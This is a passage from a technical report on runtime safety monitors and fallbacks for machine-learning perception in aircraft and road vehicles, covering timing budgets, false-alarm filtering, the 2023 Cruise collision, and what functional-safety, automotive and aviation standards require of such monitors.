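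3. A safety monitor compares that output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross.
4. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a recovery function.
5. A switch passes on the recovery function's output and blocks the complex function's.
6. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within its limits. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

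Recovery can end with the complex function back in control or with the aircraft continuing safely on the recovery function. If the aircraft crosses the outer limits, the whole arrangement has failed.

The best-known example is the ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the "complex function" is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021), and then returns control to the pilot.

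ASTM also requires designers to work out where the arrangement gives protection. At each operating point, there must be a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it:

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where each R is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle and each M is the set that one monitor covers. Suppose a drone's monitor works from 0 to 100 metres but its only fallback is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open. The drone has no protection below 30 metres, however good its monitor is, so the team must add another fallback or forbid the complex function at those heights.

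Torens and colleagues point out that the pattern gives only general guidance on where to set the thresholds and does not prescribe when or how to switch, which leaves important choices to the designer. The pattern also restricts the monitor and the recovery function to data that engineers have shown to be reliable, so a landing system's fallback cannot steer by the runway detector's bounding boxes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the architecture to perception itself, with a learned component and a safety component that cooperate.

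### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is available | Runway example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | The next stage can manage briefly without it | Estimate the position from inertial sensors until the next good image | The estimate gets worse if the alarms continue |
| Switch to a simpler function | A function exists that does not depend on the suspect data | Continue on satellite navigation or a radio landing aid | It may be less accurate or unavailable at that airport |
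| Reach a safe state | The vehicle can get to one from where it is | Abandon the landing and climb away | It uses fuel, and the aircraft must still land somewhere |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is alert, informed and has enough time | The pilot lands by eye | In haze, the pilot may not see the runway either |

A system can use these responses in turn. It might ignore a single bad image, switch to another position source after half a second of alarms, and abandon the landing if the two remaining sources disagree.

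The right response also depends on the type of error. For DLR's air taxi, a false detection of a person on the landing site is harmless if the aircraft can hover and look again, land elsewhere or ask a pilot. Torens and colleagues warn that repeated false detections could use up these options, and that an attacker could cause them at several sites at once. Failing to detect a person is immediately dangerous because the aircraft would start to land.

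A pilot who may have to take over needs some warning. Torens and colleagues propose a light that comes on when the monitor rejects an image, along with a count of rejections in the last 30 seconds. They also ask whether the learned component should ever regain control after an alarm. If not, one false alarm ends its use for the flight; otherwise, the designer must specify the conditions for its return. Nesti and colleagues used both rules on a small rover, where speed limits lifted automatically when an obstacle was no longer close, but a person had to acknowledge a full safety stop.

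### The timing budget

ASTM requires designers to account for all the time from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery. Consider a car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can detect obstacles 60 metres away. The times below are assumptions for illustration:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image, at 30 per second | 0.03 s | 0.7 m |
| Run the model and the monitor | 0.10 s | 2.0 m |
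| Wait for two more images to confirm the alarm | 0.07 s | 1.3 m |
| Switch to the fallback | 0.05 s | 1.0 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.30 s | 6.0 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 3.33 s | 33.3 m |
| Total | 3.88 s | 44.3 m |

The car stops with almost 16 metres to spare. A car can stop in time if vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R, where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, a its deceleration and R the sensing range. With the same delay of 0.55 seconds, the highest safe speed is about 24 metres per second. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the highest safe speed drops to about 17 metres per second, so the car in the example would be going too fast. Improving the monitor could not fix this, because braking alone would take 67 metres.

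The budget also shows when a handover is possible. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, the car travels 100 metres in that time, well beyond its sensing range. Handover therefore suits problems the system can predict, such as the approaching end of a mapped area, but the car must brake by itself for a sudden obstacle.

### Filtering alarms

A monitor checking 30 images per second checks 108,000 images an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per image produces 1,080 false alarms an hour, which is intolerable if the car brakes at each one.

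A simple filter triggers the response only when at least three of the last five images have raised an alarm. If false alarms are independent, the probability of this for any five images is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985.

Across 108,000 overlapping sets of five, this comes to about one response an hour. Some neighbouring sets contain the same cluster of alarms, so there are closer to 0.6 separate responses an hour.

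The filter also delays the response to real alarms. If the monitor flags every bad image, the third alarm comes 0.07 seconds after the first, as in the budget above. A weaker monitor makes the delay much longer. If it has a 50 percent chance of flagging each bad image, independently of the others, a given set of five bad images triggers the response only 50 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, the set triggers the response only 6 percent of the time.

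In practice, false alarms are not independent, because their causes usually last longer than a thirtieth of a second. A low sun or a wet patch of road may look almost the same in ten successive images. If all 1,080 false alarms an hour came in runs of ten, all 108 runs would pass the filter. Even if only a tenth of them did, there would still be about 11 responses an hour, roughly 18 times the 0.6 an hour for independent images.

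A team should therefore measure the filtered rate on continuous recordings, since shuffled test images would hide these runs. It could filter out runs of ten by requiring eleven successive alarms, but this would delay the response by 0.33 seconds, or 6.7 metres at 20 metres per second. The car would lose less distance if it eased off the accelerator at the first alarm and braked firmly only when later images confirmed it. ASTM advises designers to state an acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole system and to prevent frequent switching, but leaves the method to them.

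### Sharing a computer with the model

A monitor in a car or drone often runs on the same small computer as the model. If the model takes 25 of the 33 milliseconds available for each image, the monitor has 8 left, too few to run the model several times to estimate its uncertainty. A slower check could run on every fifth image, but the car might then travel another 3.3 metres before the first alarm.

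Simple monitors need very little time. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, calculating the value that triggers the switch took at most 0.4 microseconds. The full loop through the neural network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds. The controller needed an answer every 4,000 microseconds, so the slowest of 10,000 measurements left only 24 to spare. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, because a correct but late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one.

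If the model and the monitor share a computer, a fault in the model could also disable the monitor. The model could overwrite the monitor's memory, occupy the processor when the monitor needs it, or block a shared data connection. Safety engineers call the absence of such effects freedom from interference. Sha requires that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always run on time.

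Nesti and colleagues enforce this separation with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones. On the rover, the safety side had its own processor cores and memory, sole control of the motors, and no internet connection. It relied on a laser scanner, while the network's side had the camera. In more than 99 percent of measurements, a round-trip message between the two sides took at most 10 microseconds.

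The team tested the separation by simulating an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safety side limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished its course without a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety side triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. However, the rover's safety functions needed two processor cores, and dividing the sensors and ports between the two sides took several attempts. A hypervisor also does not protect against a failure of the shared chip or power supply, so the most critical systems may need separate hardware.

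### Whether the monitor should carry all the safety duties

Many designs treat the model as untrustworthy and assign every safety duty to the monitor and the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable. This division lets engineers concentrate their most rigorous work on a small, simple part. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect it to let manufacturers update the complex function with fewer changes to the aircraft's certification.

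One engineer interviewed about specifying monitors objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. A calculation supports this view. Suppose the system may act on at most one wrong output in 10,000 images. If the model is wrong on 20 percent of images, the monitor may miss at most one error in 2,000. If the model is wrong on 1 percent, the monitor may miss one in 100, provided the team measures the miss rate on that model's own errors. Even with a perfect monitor, the less accurate model would also need the fallback on at least a fifth of images, and each emergency stop or abandoned landing carries some risk.

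Nesti's rover shows how a design can depend on the model without setting a formal safety requirement for it. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the team made the safety zones at the sides small to avoid constant false stops. They considered these zones sufficient because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. A designer who relies on such a property should state it as a safety requirement and enforce it outside the network.

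The monitor can take on all the duties if it can measure the hazard independently and the fallback can always prevent the harm, as with a drone that must stay inside a boundary. But the monitor may be little better than the model at recognising a pedestrian or a runway. For such tasks, the team should set a maximum error rate for the model in each important condition, and a maximum miss rate for the monitor on the errors that remain. ASTM likewise warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

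### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A human driver had struck her first, throwing her into the car's path, and fled. Cruise commissioned a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a single timeline:

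| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead; the car is travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) |
| −0.25 s | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
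| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The first delay exceeded the time available. At 8 m/s² of braking, the car needed about 4.2 metres to stop, which left roughly 0.3 seconds to react, but it took 0.53 seconds to send the braking command. Exponent likewise found that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane.

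The second movement was a fallback that went wrong. After a collision, the car was designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", in this case by pulling over. The term means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, though Koopman notes that the risk need not be the lowest possible. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors that led the car to continue: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a monitor that checked only for such faults would have raised no alarm.

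Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again. A stationary car can block traffic and emergency vehicles, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars doing so. But even a half-minute pause would have given the staff time to see what had happened, and a shorter one is hard to justify after a collision with a person.

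California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, alleging that the company had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant officials to see the dragging in a full video, but that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly and nobody pointed it out.

The pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), dragging the person further. The car never detected that someone was trapped underneath, but it did detect that a wheel was slipping, and that simple check cut the manoeuvre short. A fallback therefore needs its own monitor and a second fallback, which for a car that has just hit someone can simply be to stay where it is.

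## What functional-safety and road-vehicle standards require

Half of the ten engineers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained that their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for ML. Committees have published several relevant documents since then. To specify a runtime monitor fully, a standard would have to answer six questions:

1. What must the monitor observe?
2. Which metric should it use?
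3. At what threshold should it raise an alarm?
4. How reliable must it be?
5. How must the system respond?
6. What evidence is enough?

The weight a document carries depends partly on its type. International Standards, Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications (PAS) can contain requirements, while Technical Reports contain only information. All are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them.

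### Hardware targets and software processes

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its current edition in 2010. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, adapts it to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 26262 in 2018 and registered a revision of the part on safety analyses in October 2024.

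IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both treat hardware differently from software. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can estimate how often. For a function in continuous use, the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million. ISO 26262 sets a similar target for hardware at its own highest level, ASIL D.

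The standards also put numbers on hardware monitors. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a monitor detects:

DC = λ_D / (λ_D + λ_U),

where λ_D is the rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_U the rate of undetected ones. IEC 61508 grades 60 percent as low coverage, 90 percent as medium and 99 percent as high. At ASIL D, safety mechanisms must leave no more than 1 percent of the hardware's failure rate as faults that could directly cause the hazard.

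For a broken wire in a pedal sensor, engineers can therefore answer all six questions. The failure model gives the alarm's voltage limits. The integrity level determines the required coverage, and the hazard analysis determines how quickly the system must reach a safe state. Failure analysis and tests with deliberately broken wires supply the evidence.

Software fails because of defects, not wear. A defect causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and nobody knows how many defects remain. The standards therefore set requirements for the development process rather than a failure rate for the software, on the assumption that a stricter process leaves fewer defects. Their tables list techniques, such as coding rules and structural tests, and show how strongly each is recommended at each integrity level.

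That assumption fails for learned components because most of their errors do not come from programming mistakes. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reviews the software tables of IEC 61508 one by one. It concludes that coding rules suit the libraries that run a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Even if the software around the runway detector followed every coding rule, the detector would still be wrong on 20 percent of the test images.

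The hardware scale also gives a sense of how far learned monitors fall short of what safety engineers expect. Dario and colleagues' three runway monitors together caught 48 percent of the detector's errors, and a hardware diagnostic with that figure would not reach the "low" grade. No standard applies this scale to a model's errors, and doing so would be hard because the share caught changes with the weather and the camera.

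IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, found no usable information about AI in the standard. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reads one table entry as advising against AI above the lowest integrity level. But that entry concerns AI used to correct faults, and according to TR 5469 it is under review, so it only weakly supports a general ban on ML detectors. Rail engineers are even more cautious, and a draft amendment to their European software standard, *Railway Applications*, would explicitly acknowledge ML's potential only in areas that are not safety-critical.

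### Hazards without a fault

Suppose low sun hides a stop sign from a car's camera, and the car drives through the junction. The camera and the computer worked, and the code contained no mistake. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it barely applies to this case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards such as a detector missing objects in glare from a low sun. It calls the detector's weakness in glare a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. Developers look for such conditions, improve the system or restrict its use, and then test for hazards they have not thought of. They stop when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which they set and justify themselves. If the criterion is at most one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 hours of representative driving without a dangerous miss to show with 95 percent confidence that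 the system meets it.

The list of triggering conditions, such as low sun, is the most useful result for a monitor's designer, because each condition is a candidate for an alarm. ISO 21448 also requires a plan for watching the system in the field. It does not set a brightness limit for low sun or the share of glare-related errors that a monitor must catch.

Its scope is also limited to functions that depend on the vehicle's understanding of its surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, notes that this excludes a learned engine controller. PAS 8800 covers both kinds of function.

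### ISO/PAS 8800 clause by clause

ISO published PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024 to extend ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. These clauses matter most for monitoring:

| Clause | Subject | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | How root causes lead to AI errors | Which causes matter in this system |
| 9 | Safety requirements, output insufficiencies, metrics and thresholds | The metrics and their values |
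| 10 | Architectural and development measures | Whether to use a monitor, and which one |
| 11 | Safety analysis and requirements for datasets | How much data is enough |
| 12 | Verification and validation | The pass mark for each test |
| 14 | Measures during operation | What to monitor and when to intervene |

Clause 6 partly addresses the missing failure model by providing a causal model that traces errors to classes of root cause, from which developers derive safety requirements. The causal model organises the search for causes, but it does not show why a particular network misread a particular image.

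Clause 9 is about restricting output insufficiencies, which are inadequate outputs that can occur without a hardware fault or programming mistake. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement either to a requirement on the vehicle or to a possible cause of insufficient outputs. They must also report any part of the input space where the AI system falls short. They can turn that report into a rule for an ODD monitor, which would reject inputs from the weak region. The subclause on metrics, measurements and threshold design is only about a page long.

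Clause 10 requires developers to define "sufficient measures" against the remaining errors and to argue that these measures are effective. A runtime monitor can be one of them. The annexes offer options. Their headings in ISO's final draft of August 2024 included out-of-distribution data, distributional shift, confidence calibration and dynamic environment monitoring, which took up less than a page. Another annex lists typical performance metrics. All the annexes are informative, so a developer can comply without using any monitor described there.

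Clause 11 requires a safety analysis of the datasets, and each dataset requirement must be traceable to an AI safety requirement. Heyn's interviewees found this link missing when they chose data out of habit. Clause 14 covers safety measures in the vehicle, collection of field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (the part of the safety case that concerns the AI), and retraining.

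### The stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025) makes the clauses easier to judge by applying them to a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI). He is a safety researcher at the University of York and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors the responsible ISO committee, so he knows the specification's intentions well.

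He derives the requirements in stages:

1. A vehicle safety analysis sets a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. The number of signs along the way converts this into a tolerable probability of missing any one sign.
3. The frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance determine how early and how often the detector must see the sign. The result is a correct detection in 95 percent of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
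4. Further requirements limit false detections and require the detected position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.
5. A single test score represents all these requirements. The detector must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many detections are correct and how well the boxes fit.

This shows how to get from a hazard to a number, and that PAS 8800 can lead to testable requirements. But an average over frames can hide a failure to meet the tolerable miss rate per sign from stage 2. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes four seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera running at 30 frames per second records the sign 120 times. If the detector found 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never found the twentieth, it would be right in 95 percent of frames, yet the car would drive past one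 stop sign in 20. A better requirement would also limit the share of signs that the detector misses for too long.

The mAP target has a similar problem, because a good score for finding signs can make up for poorly fitting boxes. Hawkins recognises this and requires developers to justify the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies the separate vehicle requirements.

The data requirements follow the four headings of AMLAS. For completeness, the dataset must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, which is too few to show each kind in every combination even once. Some combinations are not viable, and he fills gaps with synthetic images, but he does not say how many combinations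 remain empty.

The example mentions a runtime monitor only briefly. The software that prepares the images may reject those that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. Hawkins sets no limits for darkness or noise, and no targets for how many of the detector's errors this check must catch or how many good images it may reject. The example covers requirements, design, data and verification, but not the clause on measures during operation.

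One test result could supply the missing alarm threshold for an ODD monitor. The chosen model kept its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins mentions that a team might agree to operate the system only up to a certain level of fog, and the monitor could raise an alarm at the level where the score falls too low. The team would still have to find a sensor or image measure that corresponds to the artificial haze, and leave a margin for its error.

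### The revision under way

ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, according to its project record. ISO first planned to split it into two specifications but dropped the proposed Part 2, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, on 16 March.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full International Standard instead. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements and a safety lifecycle. Both are at the start of the standards process, so PAS 8800 is still the document to use in December 2026.

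Part 2 is unlikely to specify how to build a monitor, because its requirements will apply to any AI technology and application. Later parts are to refine them for specific methods such as ML. Two other projects, both begun on 2 June 2026, are closer to what the interviewees wanted. One, planned as ISO TR 25026, will describe metrics for evaluating the safety of AI in vehicles (DIN, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*). The other, listed as TR 25016, will provide worked examples (DIN, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*). Both will be Technical Reports, which cannot impose requirements.

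### Monitor designs in TR 5469

The most concrete advice on monitors comes from TR 5469, which applies to every industry. It first sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can developers show that it is safe? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards | The library that runs a neural network |
| II | Only partly with existing standards, but extra methods can fill the gap | A deep learning model for which such methods exist |
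| III | No, because no known methods are sufficient | A deep learning model for which they do not |

A second scale describes how the system uses AI. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, such as braking a car based on the output of a learned detector. An example of level A2 is AI that only diagnoses problems. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, strict separation prevents the AI from affecting it.

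The second scale gives designers a reason to use a conventional monitor. If a simple monitor and fallback can guarantee safety on their own, the learned controller can move from level A1 to level C, or even to level D if something like the hypervisor on Nesti and colleagues' rover separates it from them. At level D, the usual risk-reduction methods apply even to Class III technology. This is the reasoning behind Simplex and the ASTM pattern for aircraft. If the monitor itself uses ML, developers have to show that it is safe too.

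TR 5469 describes monitors for inputs, outputs and internal states, which roughly match the types in Dario and colleagues' classification. Besides overconfident scores and late alarms, it warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions. It also warns that tight limits on the output can make the system behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using ML.

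TR 5469 advises developers who use AI in the monitor to consider how independent it is of the model. They can make it more independent by using different training data, labelling rules, teams, sensors and hardware. The report gives no measure of how much independence is enough, so developers still have to measure how often the monitor misses the model's errors.

TR 5469 also lists four points for monitor developers: which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system should do after an alarm. These overlap with the six questions, but the developer has to supply the answers. The report recommends a statistical confidence interval for the error rate as evidence, and notes that the interval holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in service.

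ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1, which will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Developers are to use it together with existing safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers Part 2, which will give guidance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Because TS 22440 is a Technical Specification, it can require what TR 5469 only suggests, which makes Part 1 the most important part for builders outside the car industry to follow.

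### UL 4600 and the UN rules

UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023). Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The developer must write a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard includes long lists of hazards and arguments for the developer to consider.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. For the claim that a monitor catches at least 90 percent of a detector's errors, the indicator could be the share of errors in recorded drives that raised no alarm. If that share rose above 10 percent, the claim would be false and the team would have to act. The developer chooses both the claim and the threshold. UL 4600 therefore covers the question about evidence in detail but leaves most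 of the other five open, and conformity does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically and specifies one monitor almost completely, but that monitor observes the driver, not the model. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as eye blinks and head movements, have shown that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds. When it judges the driver unavailable, it must immediately give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop.

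The regulation sets a minimum detection range for sensors and requires the car to detect and compensate for conditions that reduce their range, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer decides how the car recognises that its range has shrunk, and the regulation sets no limit on how often monitoring may miss errors made by learned components.

After sale, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents that involve the system while it is engaged, manage gaps that come to light and report critical incidents to the approval authority. In 2024 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted guidelines for automated driving in general. They extend the idea of in-service monitoring and reporting and were meant to prepare for a broader regulation.

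Two ISO documents support this kind of work. ISO/TS 5083, published in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, gives guidance on safety before and after deployment. ISO TS 25536, still a working draft, will recommend ways to assess automated driving from its record on the road.

### How far the complaint holds

The table compares the documents on the six questions. "Developer" means that the document leaves the answer to whoever builds the system:

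| Document | What to monitor | Metric | Threshold | Reliability of the monitor | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, for hardware faults | Dangerous faults | Failure rate and coverage | Developer, from a failure model | Numerical targets | Safe state in time | Set analyses and tests |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, for learned errors | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | General principles | Process evidence only |
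| ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions | Developer | Developer | Developer | General measures | Tests against the developer's own criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Options | Options | Guidance on design; developer sets values | Developer | Options | Assurance argument and listed documents |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Inputs, outputs, internal states | Options | Developer | Independence, without a number | Switch to a fallback or limit the output | Suggestions |
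| UL 4600 | Developer, with prompts | Indicators the developer chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer, with prompts | Safety case and independent assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver, faults, sensor range | Partly fixed | Partly fixed | No target for learned errors | Mostly fixed | Tests and audit for approval |

Technical guidance on monitors now exists. TR 5469 describes the main kinds of monitor and their weaknesses, and PAS 8800 connects monitors to safety requirements, data and field measures. The claim that such guidance was absent was fair when Heyn and colleagues published their interviews in 2023.

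None of these documents gives a general alarm threshold for a learned monitor or states what share of a model's errors the monitor must catch. They also provide no complete procedure for calculating either number from an integrity level. A team can find advice on which monitor to try, but has to work out for itself when the monitor is good enough.

### Why committees leave the numbers open

According to the introduction to ISO's PAS 8800, the committee considered it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the methods change so quickly. It instead described principles for building an argument for each project.

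The evidence on monitors supports two reasons for standards not to prescribe a particular method. First, no method won consistently in the OpenOOD benchmark, so a standard that prescribed one would have served some users poorly. The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a false alarm in each use. Second, standards last a long time, and the current edition of IEC 61508 is older than almost every learned monitor a team would consider today.

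The opposing view is that nobody can audit a requirement for "sufficient measures". Suppose one supplier's monitor catches half of its detector's errors on ordinary images, while another supplier reports that its monitor catches 90 percent on images with artificial fog. Both suppliers could argue coherently that their measures are sufficient. An assessor can check that each supplier chose a metric and explained the choice, but has no agreed basis for rejecting either. With hardware, the assessor can compare a measured coverage of 97 percent with the required 99 percent. Open requirements may also favour suppliers who write good arguments, and two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same product.

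Defenders of safety cases can reply that an assessor can still reject weak reasoning, and that developers may aim for a fixed number if they are given one. A detector could reach an mAP of 0.90 and still miss every faded sign. But that risk is a better argument against a universal pass mark than against common rules for measurement.

A standard could specify how developers measure a monitor's performance and leave the required performance to the hazard analysis. For each important operating condition, it could require them to report how many errors the model made, what share of those the monitor caught and how many correct outputs it rejected. It could also require test images not used for tuning and a confidence interval for each result. A supplier claiming 90 percent because its monitor caught nine of ten errors would then have to report a range from about 55 to nearly 100 percent, and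 an assessor could reject the claim without favouring any particular kind of monitor. The planned TR 25026 could define such measures, but only a document with requirements, such as a later part of ISO 8800, could make reporting them mandatory.

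## What aviation guidance requires

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a runtime monitor as one option among several. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, makes monitoring a separate objective but leaves most of the engineering choices to the developer.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a learned model

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. The rigour required depends on the design assurance level (DAL), aviation's version of an integrity level. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety.

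Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and, for more critical software, measure how much of the code their tests execute. For example, if a requirement calls for a warning when the landing gear is up below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the lines that produce the warning, and a coverage tool can show whether any test ran them.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why neither check works for a neural network. No single weight in a runway detector corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway at dusk". Every image also passes through the same neurons, so a single test image can produce 100 percent coverage, and a test suite can reach full coverage without any dusk images.

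DO-178C still suits the code that runs the network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates the trained model, which it treats as a mathematical function, from its implementation, which it considers "entirely traditional". The FAA finds existing software guidance inadequate for the model. It also expects failure analysis to be difficult, because engineers may be unable to identify how the model can behave incorrectly.

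### Learning assurance

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, known as Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), defines learning assurance as all the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with unseen data and withstand disturbances.

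Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. In a 2020 project, EASA and Daedalean extended this to a W by adding a stage for learning. For the runway detector, the team would specify and check the data, train the model and test it on independent images. The team would then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion had not made it worse.

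One objective calls for a numerical bound on how well the model generalises. A simple bound for n independent test images is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

which holds with probability 1 − δ. Dario and colleagues' detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 images, so with δ = 0.05 its true error rate would be at most 22.8 percent if the images were independent. But the bound describes an average and cannot reveal which output is wrong during a particular landing, so the system needs monitoring as well.

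EASA will initially accept supervised learning only below DAL B, because developers still lack methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels. A camera-based landing system may well need DAL B or higher. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a US report, assigns a comparable function to DAL A, the highest level. A system that only gives the pilot a second opinion could have a lower level.

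A monitor might not lower the level either. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower level if an independent part protects against its failure. EASA rules out such reductions for items within an "AI/ML constituent", meaning the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A team that hopes to justify a lower level with a separate, conventional monitor should settle early with EASA whether this is acceptable.

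### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The monitoring objectives appear under explainability, which may surprise a reader who expects them under safety. EASA defines explainability broadly, as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It then divides the subject by audience:

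| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers |
| Purpose | Find errors and bias, support approval, investigate incidents | Understand and anticipate what the system does |
| Runway example | The detector's score and all monitor results for an approach | "Image too dark: do not use camera position" |

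The monitoring and recording objectives are for engineers, though EASA notes that monitor results may also help inform pilots. Three earlier objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-03, require the developer to identify who needs explanations, what explanations they need and which methods will provide them. For image networks, EASA gives saliency maps and local approximation as example methods, and expects this list to change with research.

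Because of this placement, the objectives require the ability to monitor and record, but they don't require the system to reject an output. A system that logged every alarm and kept using the detector could meet the objectives as written, so the requirement to respond to alarms has to come from the safety assessment.

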